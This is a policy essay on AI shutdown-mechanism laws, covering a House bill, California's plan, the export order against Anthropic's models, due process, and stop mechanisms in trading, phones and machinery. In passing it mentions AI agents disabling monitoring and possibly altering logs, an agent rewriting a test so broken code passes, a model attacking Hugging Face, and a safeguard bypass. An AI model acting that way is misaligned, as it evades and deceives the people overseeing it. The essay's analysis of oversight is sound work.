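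Vermeer worries that companies won't use a shutdown mechanism even where it is easy to build. A shutdown costs money and may help competitors, so a manager who sees an ambiguous alarm has reasons to wait. Bystanders can also fail to act even when they have nothing to lose. Perez describes a February 2026 accident in which a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. People walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

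Perez also had two language models from different companies independently classify about 1,400 reported cases of harm involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. The 80% figure does not measure how often switches fail, because many of the cases involved deepfakes, fraud or biased risk scores, and incidents that somebody stops early are less likely to be reported.

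In cases where a stop was possible but absent, the reason depended on the type of harm. For fraud, deepfakes and similar harms, people mostly had some practical way to intervene but no clear authority to use it. For physical harms and AI agents, they mostly lacked the technical means. A duty to build a shutdown mechanism would therefore help most with agents, the main subject of the current bills, and would do little about deepfakes.

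Perez would place the duty on everyone who can halt an agent, including developers, cloud companies and customers. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that even without a law, companies already ask suppliers for contract terms that let them stop an AI system. Such terms would help Larkfield's customers but not people outside the contract, such as Moss.

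The people who control the different switches also need to practise using them together. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends regular simulations for AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies. Larkfield's switch might work when its own engineers test it, but a joint exercise at 3 a.m. might still show that nobody has a number for reaching the cloud company at night.

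## Whether a duty to build can be separated from a government power to shut down

Many critics of kill-switch bills object more to letting a government official shut down an AI system than to requiring companies to build the switch. Kennedy's Senate bill avoids that objection by leaving the shutdown decision to the company. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) and California's recommendations combine the duty to build with government shutdown orders, which raise harder questions about evidence, speech and fair procedure.

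### How each shutdown order would work

The federal procedure described below comes from the bill as introduced in the US House of Representatives, and most of the details of California's procedure come from the outline by UA.News.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | State officials |
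| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control |
| Limit on the order | Proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
| When it takes effect | As soon as practicable | Immediately |
| Reconsideration | Company may ask within 48 hours; no answer within five days counts as a refusal | Left to the legislature |
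| Court review | D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days | Company may seek a temporary injunction |
| When it ends | No date or condition | When the imminent danger has passed |
| What follows | An audit of compliance and a report to Congress | A state investigation and updated safety guidance |
| Maximum penalty for defiance | $20 million a day | Left to the legislature |

Suppose the Secretary orders Larkfield to stop its agent at noon on a Monday. Larkfield has until noon on Wednesday to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary then has five days to reply, so the answer might not come until the following Monday. The order stays in force throughout. If Larkfield ignored it for that week, the most it could owe is:

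7 days × $20 million a day = $140 million

If Larkfield earns $500 million a year from the agent, obeying costs much less:

$500 million ÷ 365 days = about $1.4 million a day in lost revenue

Larkfield would almost certainly obey the order before challenging it. It could go to court without waiting for the Secretary's answer, because the bill does not make reconsideration a condition of judicial review. Federal courts can usually suspend an agency's order while they examine it, and the bill does not change that power. But if the court found the order unlawful, the bill would give Larkfield no compensation.

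The difference between the two triggers would matter most in a case of deliberate misuse. Suppose a customer is using Larkfield's model to plan a biological attack, and Larkfield refuses to believe it. The Secretary would probably have to wait until ten people had died, because the model has not escaped anyone's control. California could act before the attack. But officials can predict wrongly, so California's trigger also makes a mistaken shutdown more likely.

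Officials also have to learn of an incident in time to order a shutdown. The House bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. A company that discovered an attack on 19 July, as OpenAI did, could report it as late as 3 August. California's report recommends 48 hours, according to CalMatters. Even 48 hours is too slow for most attacks by AI agents, so a shutdown order is mainly useful against a developer that knows about a continuing danger and won't stop it.

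### What the Anthropic order showed about existing powers

Before the June order cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, officials tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

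The Commerce Department then used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

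Whether the order was lawful depends largely on whether using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that it does. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. But Fable 5 customers receive only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

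Commerce could reply that customers can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to an enormous number of questions. The essay finds this reply weak, because the rules do not treat handing over a program in machine-readable form as a release, even though an expert could, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

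Commerce also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from listed countries, including Russia and China, although its order also applied to people outside that group, such as a Canadian nurse. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls.

Even if the order was lawful, export control is a poor way to stop a rogue system. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, its American customers would have kept both models. If an American customer's agent attacked an American freight company, there would be no obvious export to control. The episode is good evidence that officials can quickly stop a model whose developer has a working shutdown mechanism and chooses to comply, but much weaker evidence that they have the legal authority to deal with a loss of control.

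### How officials could misuse the power

In June, outsiders could not tell whether Commerce's order was meant to protect the country or punish Anthropic. Commerce could have resolved much of this uncertainty by publishing its reasons. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models, though it did ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) allowed that the order might reflect a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response, but did not see it as a deliberate move against Europe.

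R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether Washington now has a kill switch it can use on American labs "every time a vulnerability surfaces". That would be a dangerous power, since all software has vulnerabilities. Using it can also backfire. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the June order hurt the people using the models to defend computer systems.

A statute could limit the government's power to shut down AI systems, but only if its terms are clear. Klaassen and Frazier complain in Lawfare that lawmakers have left the decision-maker, the scope and the trigger unclear. Their criticism about the decision-maker is fair to the bills as a group, but H.R. 9917 names the Secretary of Homeland Security. That bill is less clear about scope. It says an order "may include" stopping inference, cutting off users or shutting the system down, so the Secretary could perhaps also order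 something not on the list, such as a halt to training.

The trigger is the weakest part because it sets high thresholds for deaths and economic damage but none for a loss of control, so any pursuit of an unintended goal outside testing could count. Suppose a customer asks Larkfield's agent to repair a program, and the agent instead rewrites the test so that the broken program passes. That is arguably a covered incident, and with enough customers it might happen every day, so a Secretary who wanted a pretext could usually find one. The main protection would then be the proportionality rule, since courts are unlikely to accept the closure of a whole service over one cheated test.

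H.R. 9917 has another weakness in the duty to build itself. A company must be able to suspend accounts and users that it "or the Secretary" has identified as a risk. A likely breach of the law or of the company's terms of service is enough, so the risk need not be catastrophic. The bill does not require the Secretary to give evidence, and it gives the user no notice or appeal.

Read strictly, the clause requires only the ability to suspend these accounts, and the Secretary could compel a suspension only through an emergency order after a covered incident. In practice, the Secretary could send Larkfield a list of names, and Larkfield might suspend their accounts to avoid displeasing its regulator. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a similar practice was unconstitutional censorship. A Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors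 lists of titles it found objectionable, and the distributors stopped selling them. Congress could avoid most of the problem by deleting "or the Secretary", and the company would still need the same technical capability.

Supporters of an order power mostly respond to these worries by proposing procedural safeguards. Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, proposes that the government bear the burden of proof, that no restriction continue without an independently validated finding and a written decision, and that orders lapse if officials miss their deadlines. Under rules like these, an independent expert would have examined the disputed bypass, and Commerce would have had to disclose its reasons.

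H.R. 9917 would partly limit the government's power to order shutdowns. It would not clearly have allowed the June order, because nobody had died from the discovery of minor software flaws and the models had not escaped. The required report to Congress would also make a purely political order riskier. But the bill does not require independent findings or set an expiry date for orders, and it leaves export controls unchanged. A future administration could still avoid the new procedure by using export letters, which Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". To prevent this, Congress would have to put similar limits on those letters.

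### Speech and due process

A company that received a shutdown order would probably argue that the order restricted speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Courts have not settled whether it also protects what an AI model produces. The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was not prepared, at that early stage of the case, to call a chatbot's output speech, though she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech.

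Even if the output is speech, the reason for the order matters. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed New York to close an adult bookshop that customers were using for prostitution, because the reason for closing it had nothing to do with the books. An order to stop Larkfield's agent breaking into Moss's network would be similar, since breaking into a network is not an expression of opinion, whereas an order to stop a chatbot because it criticised the president would be censorship.

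The June order falls somewhere in between, because officials were worried about information that Fable 5 could give people. Export rules exempt widely disseminated software, and a sanctions law exempts "informational materials". Harvard Law Review regards both exemptions as expressions of First Amendment values, and Legion Legaltech argues in its lawsuit that the models are informational materials. The government could cite the TikTok case in reply. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the law affected speech, but upheld it on national-security grounds.

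A bare duty to build hardly raises this problem, because Larkfield could comply for years without withholding any answers. Its best argument against the duty might be the one Apple made in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a dead gunman's phone. Apple said that forcing it to write code was forcing it to speak. The FBI got into the phone another way and dropped its request, so the courts never settled the point. The argument looks weak against a safety feature, because regulators already require carmakers to install electronic stability control, which depends on software, and a developer could choose its own way of stopping its model.

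Due process is the constitutional right to fair procedure before the government takes someone's property or liberty. The government must normally offer a hearing first, but courts make an exception for emergencies if a hearing follows promptly. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a federal power to halt dangerous mining immediately. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief and had a right to a decision within five days. H.R. 9917 has the same five-day period, but it treats silence as a refusal, so Larkfield might never learn why it had lost.

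Larkfield would also want to see the evidence. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind-farm projects near a Navy site. The D.C. Circuit, which would also hear Larkfield's case, held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. H.R. 9917 does not mention this right, so the court would probably have to supply it. Writing it into the bill would be better, since a company losing money every day should not have to go to court to find out what it is accused of doing.

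The duty to build needs no emergency procedure, because the government can hold an ordinary hearing before it fines a developer for a missing mechanism. But the duty raises two constitutional questions of its own, one of which is fair notice. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings of indecency against broadcasters because the FCC had not warned them that brief nudity or a single swear word could break its rules. A developer fined for being unable to "shut down" its system could make the same complaint if the agency never defined the term.

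It is also unclear whether an agency could impose the fine itself. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company accused of securities fraud had a right to a jury, so the SEC could not impose a fine in its own proceedings. The Court distinguished an older case, *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let an agency fine employers for breaking new workplace-safety rules. A duty to have a shutdown mechanism looks more like a workplace-safety rule than like fraud, but a company facing a $200 million fine would argue otherwise. Congress could avoid the argument by having the government sue for the penalty in court.

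### State law and the FRONTIER Act

Congress can preempt, or override, state law. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Neither a duty to build a shutdown mechanism nor a shutdown order is on that list. But California also wants licensed outside bodies to test each developer's mechanism, which sounds like an audit, and it wants reports within 48 hours. If the FRONTIER Act passed as introduced, California might be able to require a shutdown mechanism but not to have outsiders test it. Its officials could also order a shutdown, but without the 48-hour reports they might not hear about the danger in time.

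On 19 November, Trahan proposed a revision that would override only the weaker state laws and keep the more protective ones, "to create a federal floor". She has not yet published bill text. A floor is easy to apply to a single number, such as a minimum wage, but harder for shutdown mechanisms. Suppose federal law required developers to be able to suspend individual users, with no time limit, while California required a complete stop within 15 minutes but no selective suspension. Neither law would be stricter on every point. The sensible solution would be to compare the laws one requirement at a time, so that a developer has to provide both individual suspension and a complete stop within 15 minutes.

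OpenAI has proposed a different arrangement, which it calls "reverse federalism". Congress would copy state laws such as California's SB 53 into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). SB 53 contains no shutdown duty, so unless Congress added one, preemption could block California's new plan without replacing it.

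The White House has also tried to hold back state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department (Gibson Dunn, *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws*, 2025). The task force can sue a state, but an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute. Lieu's office said the day after the order that only Congress can set a national framework that preempts state laws.

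Lieu has said that federal rules could preempt state ones once Congress sets a reasonable standard, but he would reject a bill that makes the federal standard a ceiling. His view will soon matter more, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November, and they take control of the House in January.

H.R. 9917 and a California law could operate together in most emergencies. If the Secretary told Larkfield to slow its agent down and California told it to stop the agent, Larkfield could obey both by stopping it. Larkfield might still argue in court that California had frustrated a federal decision to use the milder measure. Congress should settle this in the bill's text, perhaps by letting a state order stand until the Secretary has reviewed it.

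### A duty without an order power

Congress has previously required companies to build a capability while regulating its use separately. Under the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, telephone companies must build networks that allow wiretaps, and a court can fine a company up to $10,000 a day for not doing so. The police still need separate legal authority for each wiretap, usually a court order, and a company employee has to help activate it.

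H.R. 9917 would work the same way with only modest edits. Congress could delete the provisions for emergency orders and the words that let the Secretary identify risky accounts. The Secretary could still investigate a developer, find that it had no shutdown mechanism and fine it up to $2 million a day. The developer would therefore be liable for lacking the mechanism even if no incident had occurred and no one had the power to order a shutdown.

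Critics can fairly reply that the separation might not last. Once every large developer can suspend selected users within minutes, a later Congress or an agency that reads its powers broadly may try to use that ability, as Commerce did in June. But the largest developers already have some form of shutdown mechanism, so refusing to enact the duty would not remove the temptation. More precise mechanisms would also have spared Anthropic's American customers in June. The risk is greater for selective suspension than for a complete stop, because officials can single out a few unpopular users much more quietly than they can turn off a service with millions of customers.

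If the law only requires developers to build a shutdown mechanism, the harder problem is a developer that has a working one and refuses to use it. Recent events tell us little about how often that would happen. OpenAI did stop its models in July, and the dispute between Anthropic and the government in June was about whether there was any serious danger. A company losing customers to a rival might well refuse even when the danger was clearer.

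A judge could deal with such a refusal. Federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm, and the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Congress could let the attorney general seek one whenever a developer refuses to stop a system that is causing serious harm. This would be slower than an order from the Secretary, though perhaps not by much, since the Secretary has to consult two other officials first. The decision would also be made by a judge, who does not answer to the president.

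A government power to order shutdowns would work much less well without a duty to build shutdown mechanisms. If Larkfield had no such mechanism, the Secretary could order it to stop its agent and fine it $20 million a day, but the agent would keep running until somebody worked out which machines to disconnect.

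## How compulsory stop mechanisms are enforced in finance, phones and machinery

On 1 August 2012, engineers at the American stockbroker Knight Capital spent 45 minutes trying to repair a faulty trading program while it kept trading. Knight lost more than $460 million. For more than a year before that, it had been breaking a rule that requires brokers to have adequate controls.

No regulator has yet enforced a shutdown law against an AI developer, but several enforce similar duties on brokers, phone shops and machine makers. Their experience suggests that a law can work when it treats the absence of a mechanism as the violation. It also suggests that companies can wrongly believe they comply, and that regulators often discover this only after an accident.

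| Duty | What an inspector can check | What the penalty attaches to | How the case differs from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US brokers' market controls | Written controls, regular reviews and the chief executive's yearly certificate | Controls that are not "reasonably designed", even without a loss | Orders reach the market only through known gateways |
| EU traders' "kill functionality" | Whether the firm can cancel its orders, and its yearly self-assessment | Being unable to cancel them | Cancelling an order leaves nothing half done |
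| California's phone lock | Any phone on sale | Each knowing retail sale of a phone without the lock | The lock works mainly by deterring thieves |
| Emergency stops on machines | The machine and its maker's technical file | Selling the machine, or having employees work at it | A machine stands in one place and visibly stops |
| EU smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically) | The seller's declaration of conformity | Left to each member state | Every computer on the network runs the same code |

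### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the program's servers still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function relied on a counter to detect when an order was complete. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and did not retest the function.

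In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so on 1 August the eighth server ran the old function instead. Without a working counter, it kept sending orders to fill customer orders that other traders had already filled. SMARS made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of others.

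Staff had a chance to prevent this, because Knight's system began sending them emails that named the old function at 8.01 a.m. It sent 97 in total, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and people generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9.30, senior staff saw on a monitoring tool that a huge position was building up, but the tool did not display the limits and could not stop the orders. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS. Its engineers worked on the live system and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which set off the old function on those as well.

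The SEC charged Knight under Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. The rule requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of their access to the market, and the chief executive must certify those controls every year. The SEC found that Knight had been in violation since at least 14 July 2011, the date brokers first had to comply. It did not need to prove that anybody at Knight knew they were breaking a rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, paid $12 million and agreed to hire an independent consultant. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

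So a regulator can treat missing controls as a violation that begins long before an accident. But nobody penalised Knight during that first year, even though the firm had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed only that problem. The SEC has since enforced the rule in cases that involved no collapse on Knight's scale. In 2014 Wedbush Securities paid $2.44 million over its weak controls on customers who traded directly through its systems.

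Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department listed the company's existing controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that Knight complied. The reviewers did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate without noticing that, because of a drafting error, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. An AI developer could similarly list all its off-switches without checking which of its systems had none.

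Knight also suggests that companies can't be relied on to protect themselves, because it omitted simple precautions even though its own money was at risk. A developer whose agent attacks strangers may have less reason to be careful, since it can hope that the strangers bear the loss. The SEC thought that a second check of the installation could have prevented Knight's disaster. The prospect of a penalty equal to 2.6% of the loss would hardly have made Knight more careful, but an inspector who asked to see SMARS stop might have.

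The rule's main weakness as a model for AI is the phrase "reasonably designed". Because of it, the SEC had to explain why each of Knight's controls was inadequate. A simpler test, such as whether Knight could stop SMARS within 15 minutes, might have missed the problem, because the engineers could presumably have disconnected the program if told to. The SEC found that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A shutdown law should therefore require both a switch and written instructions on who decides to use it and what signs they should act on.

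### Kill functionality in European trading

European law is closer to the AI bills because it requires a specific mechanism. Under Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel "any or all of its unexecuted orders" in an emergency, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". This covers orders from individual traders, whole desks and, where relevant, clients. The firm must also know which algorithm and which person is responsible for each order. A firm that can only cancel everything at once therefore does not comply, just as a developer that could only shut off its model for everyone would not comply with the House bill.

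The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2017), told trading firms that they did not have to connect all their systems to one button, so long as they could cancel any or all of their orders immediately. It is sensible to require a result and let firms choose the design, and this approach would suit AI developers whose models run in several data centres on different companies' machines.

Under the regulation's *General Organisational Requirements*, compliance staff must at all times either have access to the kill functionality or be able to contact somebody who does. Article 9 also requires a yearly self-assessment. The firm's risk staff write a validation report on its trading systems and controls, its internal auditors check the report, and senior management approve it. The firm must fix any problems identified in the report.

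Knight's fault arrived with an update only days before the loss, which is a reason to doubt that yearly self-assessment is enough. The European rules partly address this. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the version Britain kept after Brexit, requires firms to have clear methods for testing a trading system before deploying or substantially updating it.

The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have a policy on their members' obligation to operate their own kill functionality. As a second safeguard, exchanges must also be able to cancel a member's orders themselves. A cloud company could similarly shut down an AI developer's system if the developer lost control of its own switch.

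EU countries must allow fines of at least €5 million or 10% of a firm's yearly turnover for breaking the algorithmic trading rules, and the regulator does not have to show a loss. The best-known penalties, however, follow accidents. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's systems blocked part of it, and the trader cancelled the rest after $1.4 billion had been sold. Two years later British regulators fined the company £61.6 million for weaknesses in the controls that should have blocked the order, even though the cancellation had worked.

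Article 12 requires less of a trading firm than a shutdown law would require of Larkfield. Cancelling an unexecuted order only withdraws an offer to trade, while a shutdown at Larkfield could leave a hospital's appointments split between two databases. The article does not require firms to undo trades they have already made.

### California's phone lock

In 2014, California passed a law to make stolen phones worthless. The bill came from George Gascón, San Francisco's district attorney, and passed the Assembly by 53 votes to 20, according to the California Senate's *SB 962* (2014). It required phones to have a feature that made their essential functions unusable when the phone was not in the owner's possession. *Smartphone thieves, meet California’s kill switch* (Kopytoff, 2014) reports that manufacturers had to build the feature in and have it turned on automatically. The California Legislature's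 *Senate Bill No. 962* (2014) applied to phones made on or after 1 July 2015 and sold in California after that date.

The California Legislature's *2017 California Code* (2017) sets a civil penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone for the "knowing retail sale" of phones without the required stop mechanism. A shop that knowingly sold 1,000 of them could owe between $500,000 and $2.5 million, even if none were stolen. Only public prosecutors can sue. An inspector can check compliance by buying a phone, which is much easier than checking what a company does during its night shift.

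If a hacker defeats the lock, the sale violates the law only if the seller already knew from the manufacturer or software provider that nobody could patch the flaw. Only the owner or someone the owner has chosen may turn the lock off. The law exempts models introduced before 2015 that nobody could reasonably re-engineer to include the lock.

#### Did the law reduce theft?

Phone thefts fell sharply, but mostly before California's requirement began. Consumer Reports estimated that thieves stole 3.1 million phones in the United States in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014. Apple had added its Activation Lock to iPhones in September 2013, almost two years before the requirement began. Reuters reported in February 2015 that iPhone thefts had dropped by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York in the 12 months after Apple added the lock.

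A comparison between brands is better evidence that the lock itself worked. In June 2014 New York's attorney general reported that robberies of iPhones in San Francisco had fallen 38% in the six months after Apple introduced the lock, while robberies of Samsung phones had risen 12%. A general fall in crime would not explain that difference. Some thieves may have switched to phones without a lock, which is a reason to require one on every brand.

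California's law deserves less credit than its supporters sometimes give it. The phone industry had already promised in April 2014 to offer an anti-theft tool on phones made after July 2015, so the law mainly ensured that the tool was on by default. That probably mattered, since many people never change a default. But nobody can measure the effect cleanly, because manufacturers sold much the same phones nationwide, which left no state to compare with California. Companies may also have acted sooner because prosecutors threatened legislation.

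Thieves have since adapted. London's police recorded about 80,000 stolen phones in 2024, many of which gangs sent abroad for resale or for parts.

The phone law is good evidence that a state can require a remote-disabling feature without ruining an industry, and that a mandate in one large state can change a product everywhere. It is weaker evidence that an AI shutdown mechanism would reduce harm, because the phone lock mostly deters theft by making it less profitable, while Larkfield's mechanism would have to work during the emergency.

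### Emergency stops on machines

The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 requires most machines to have at least one emergency stop. The control must be easy to see and reach, and must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. A new regulation, due to replace the directive on 20 January 2027, keeps the requirement.

The directive treats an emergency stop as a backup for other safety measures, so a manufacturer can't leave off the guards and rely on the stop instead. It also exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not make the machine stop any sooner. The model clause has no such exemption, so it would punish the tightly confined Larkfield. Legislators could add one, but it might excuse the companies that were most wrong about their systems. A machine maker can measure how long a blade takes to stop,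 while an AI developer would be relying on its own estimate of how well the confinement works.

For most machines, the manufacturer certifies its own work. It assesses the risks, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. If it follows a recognised standard, such as ISO 13850 for emergency stops, the authorities presume the machine meets the requirements that standard covers. Some especially dangerous machines, including certain saws and presses, need an outside body's approval unless the manufacturer has fully followed such standards. Authorities can demand the file, test the machine and take it off the market. In Britain, which adopted the same system, supplying a machine without a required stop is an offence even if nobody has been injured.

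American workplace rules show how to choose a stopping time. On some metal presses, a light beam stops the machine when a worker's hand crosses it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, requires the beam to be far enough away that the press stops before the hand arrives. The agency assumes that a hand moves at 63 inches per second, so for a press that takes 0.2 seconds to stop, the minimum distance is:

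63 inches per second × 0.2 seconds = 12.6 inches

If the brake wears and the stopping time doubles, the beam has to be twice as far away. The employer must therefore check the brake every week. OSHA can fine an employer before anyone is hurt. In 2025 the maximum fine was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one.

An AI law could use the same reasoning. Suppose Larkfield finds that an escaped agent would need about an hour to do serious damage, and that its staff take 35 minutes to notice and decide. The switch then has to work within 25 minutes. For a faster agent, Larkfield would need either a faster switch or an earlier alarm. A single limit of 15 minutes for every system would be easier to enforce, but it would be too strict for some systems and useless for others. Setting limits this way is harder for AI than for machinery because nobody can predict how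 fast next year's agents will act with as much confidence as they can estimate the speed of a hand.

### The EU's smart-contract rule

A smart contract is a program that carries out an agreement automatically, usually on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. For example, it might release a factory's data to a customer once the customer pays. Article 36 of the EU's Data Act requires sellers of smart contracts used for sharing data to include a way to safely terminate or interrupt them, along with access controls and archives of the transactions and code, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. Sellers must assess their own products and sign a declaration of conformity, and each member state sets its own penalties.

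The duty has applied since 12 September 2025, but the European Commission soon proposed to delete it. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) gives the Commission's reasons. There were no agreed standards, terms such as "robustness" were not clearly defined, and companies did not know how to assess their own compliance. The Commission also thought a termination mechanism might be incompatible with public blockchains, whose records nobody can alter.

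Brando Benifei, who drafted the committee's opinion, wants to keep Article 36. He accepts that the legal uncertainty is a problem but argues that deleting the article would remove minimum safeguards from automated systems.

The rule was still in force in early December 2026. The proposal to delete it is in a different part of the Digital Omnibus from the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules. Member states have agreed a negotiating position on this part, but talks will not begin until the European Parliament agrees its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

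The technical objection seems overstated. A programmer can write a pause function into a smart contract before releasing it, and several large digital currencies have one. An unalterable record helps because no user can remove the function from the original contract, whereas each user of an open-weight AI model has a separate copy and can change it. The objection is stronger for smart contracts designed so that nobody controls them.

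The complaint about missing standards is more serious. The House bill risks repeating the mistake because its duty could begin before the agency's standards exist. A company then cannot tell whether it complies, and the Commission's proposal shows that this confusion can become an argument for repealing the whole duty.

### What would prove that a developer complies

Suppose a California inspector wants to know whether Larkfield can stop its agent within 15 minutes. A signed declaration proves little, as Knight's certificate showed. The best evidence is an unannounced drill.

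The inspector could start a harmless test agent on an ordinary customer account, let it launch several sub-agents through two cloud companies, and then tell Larkfield's on-call engineer to stop it. The inspector should record when the engineer answered, when Larkfield decided to act, when it stopped accepting requests and when the last session ended. Separate times would help show why a response was slow. For example, the engineer might have taken 12 of the 15 minutes to find a password, a delay that faster software would not fix.

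Stopping one test agent does not prove that Larkfield can stop everything, though. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its agent, a real shutdown would cost surprisingly little in revenue:

$500 million ÷ 8,760 hours = about $57,000 an hour

A 15-minute stop would therefore cost about $14,000. The disruption to customers would matter more, but Larkfield could limit it by shutting down a tenth of its machines at a time and moving customers to the others. Ten drills would test every machine. Larkfield should also occasionally rehearse a complete stop on a separate copy of the system, because some failures appear only when everything stops together.

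How often should it test? Engineers who design safety systems for chemical plants use a simple approximation for the chance that a device will be broken when somebody needs it. They multiply how often hidden faults occur by half the time between tests. If Larkfield's mechanism develops a hidden fault once every five years, the results are:

Yearly tests: 1/5 × 1/2 = 10%

Monthly tests: 1/5 × 1/24 = 0.8%

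This assumes that each test would reveal any fault and that faults occur at a steady rate. Larkfield changes its software far more often than a chemical plant changes its valves, so it should also run a test after every major update.

Logs can cover the time between drills, but an agent that can disable monitoring, as OpenAI's could, might also alter the logs. Larkfield should keep its shutdown records on separate machines. An inspector should compare them with the cloud companies' records of which machines were running, because a developer could fake its own records much more easily than a cloud company's.

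#### Who should run the test

Newsom's September order, California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), asked for advice on a kill switch whose effectiveness an independent verification organisation would check "on an ongoing basis". It also asked whether such organisations should work inside developers' laboratories. The resulting 85-page report is meant to make sure audits are accurate "and not just regulatory theater", as the Los Angeles Times put it in *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

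Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards and the verification organisations would turn them into tests. UA.News reported that these organisations would assess developers continually, have sufficient access to the models and give state regulators unredacted findings. According to the Governor of California, testing would cover training and development as well as deployment. Testing before deployment would help with unreleased models like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

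Testers may go easy on the companies that pay them. Rif Saurous, who works at the nonprofit evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, CalMatters reported. OpenAI provided the credits for the roughly $400,000 of AI processing that METR used to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). An investigator that depends on the company for the means to investigate is in a weak position, though that does not mean METR's findings were wrong.

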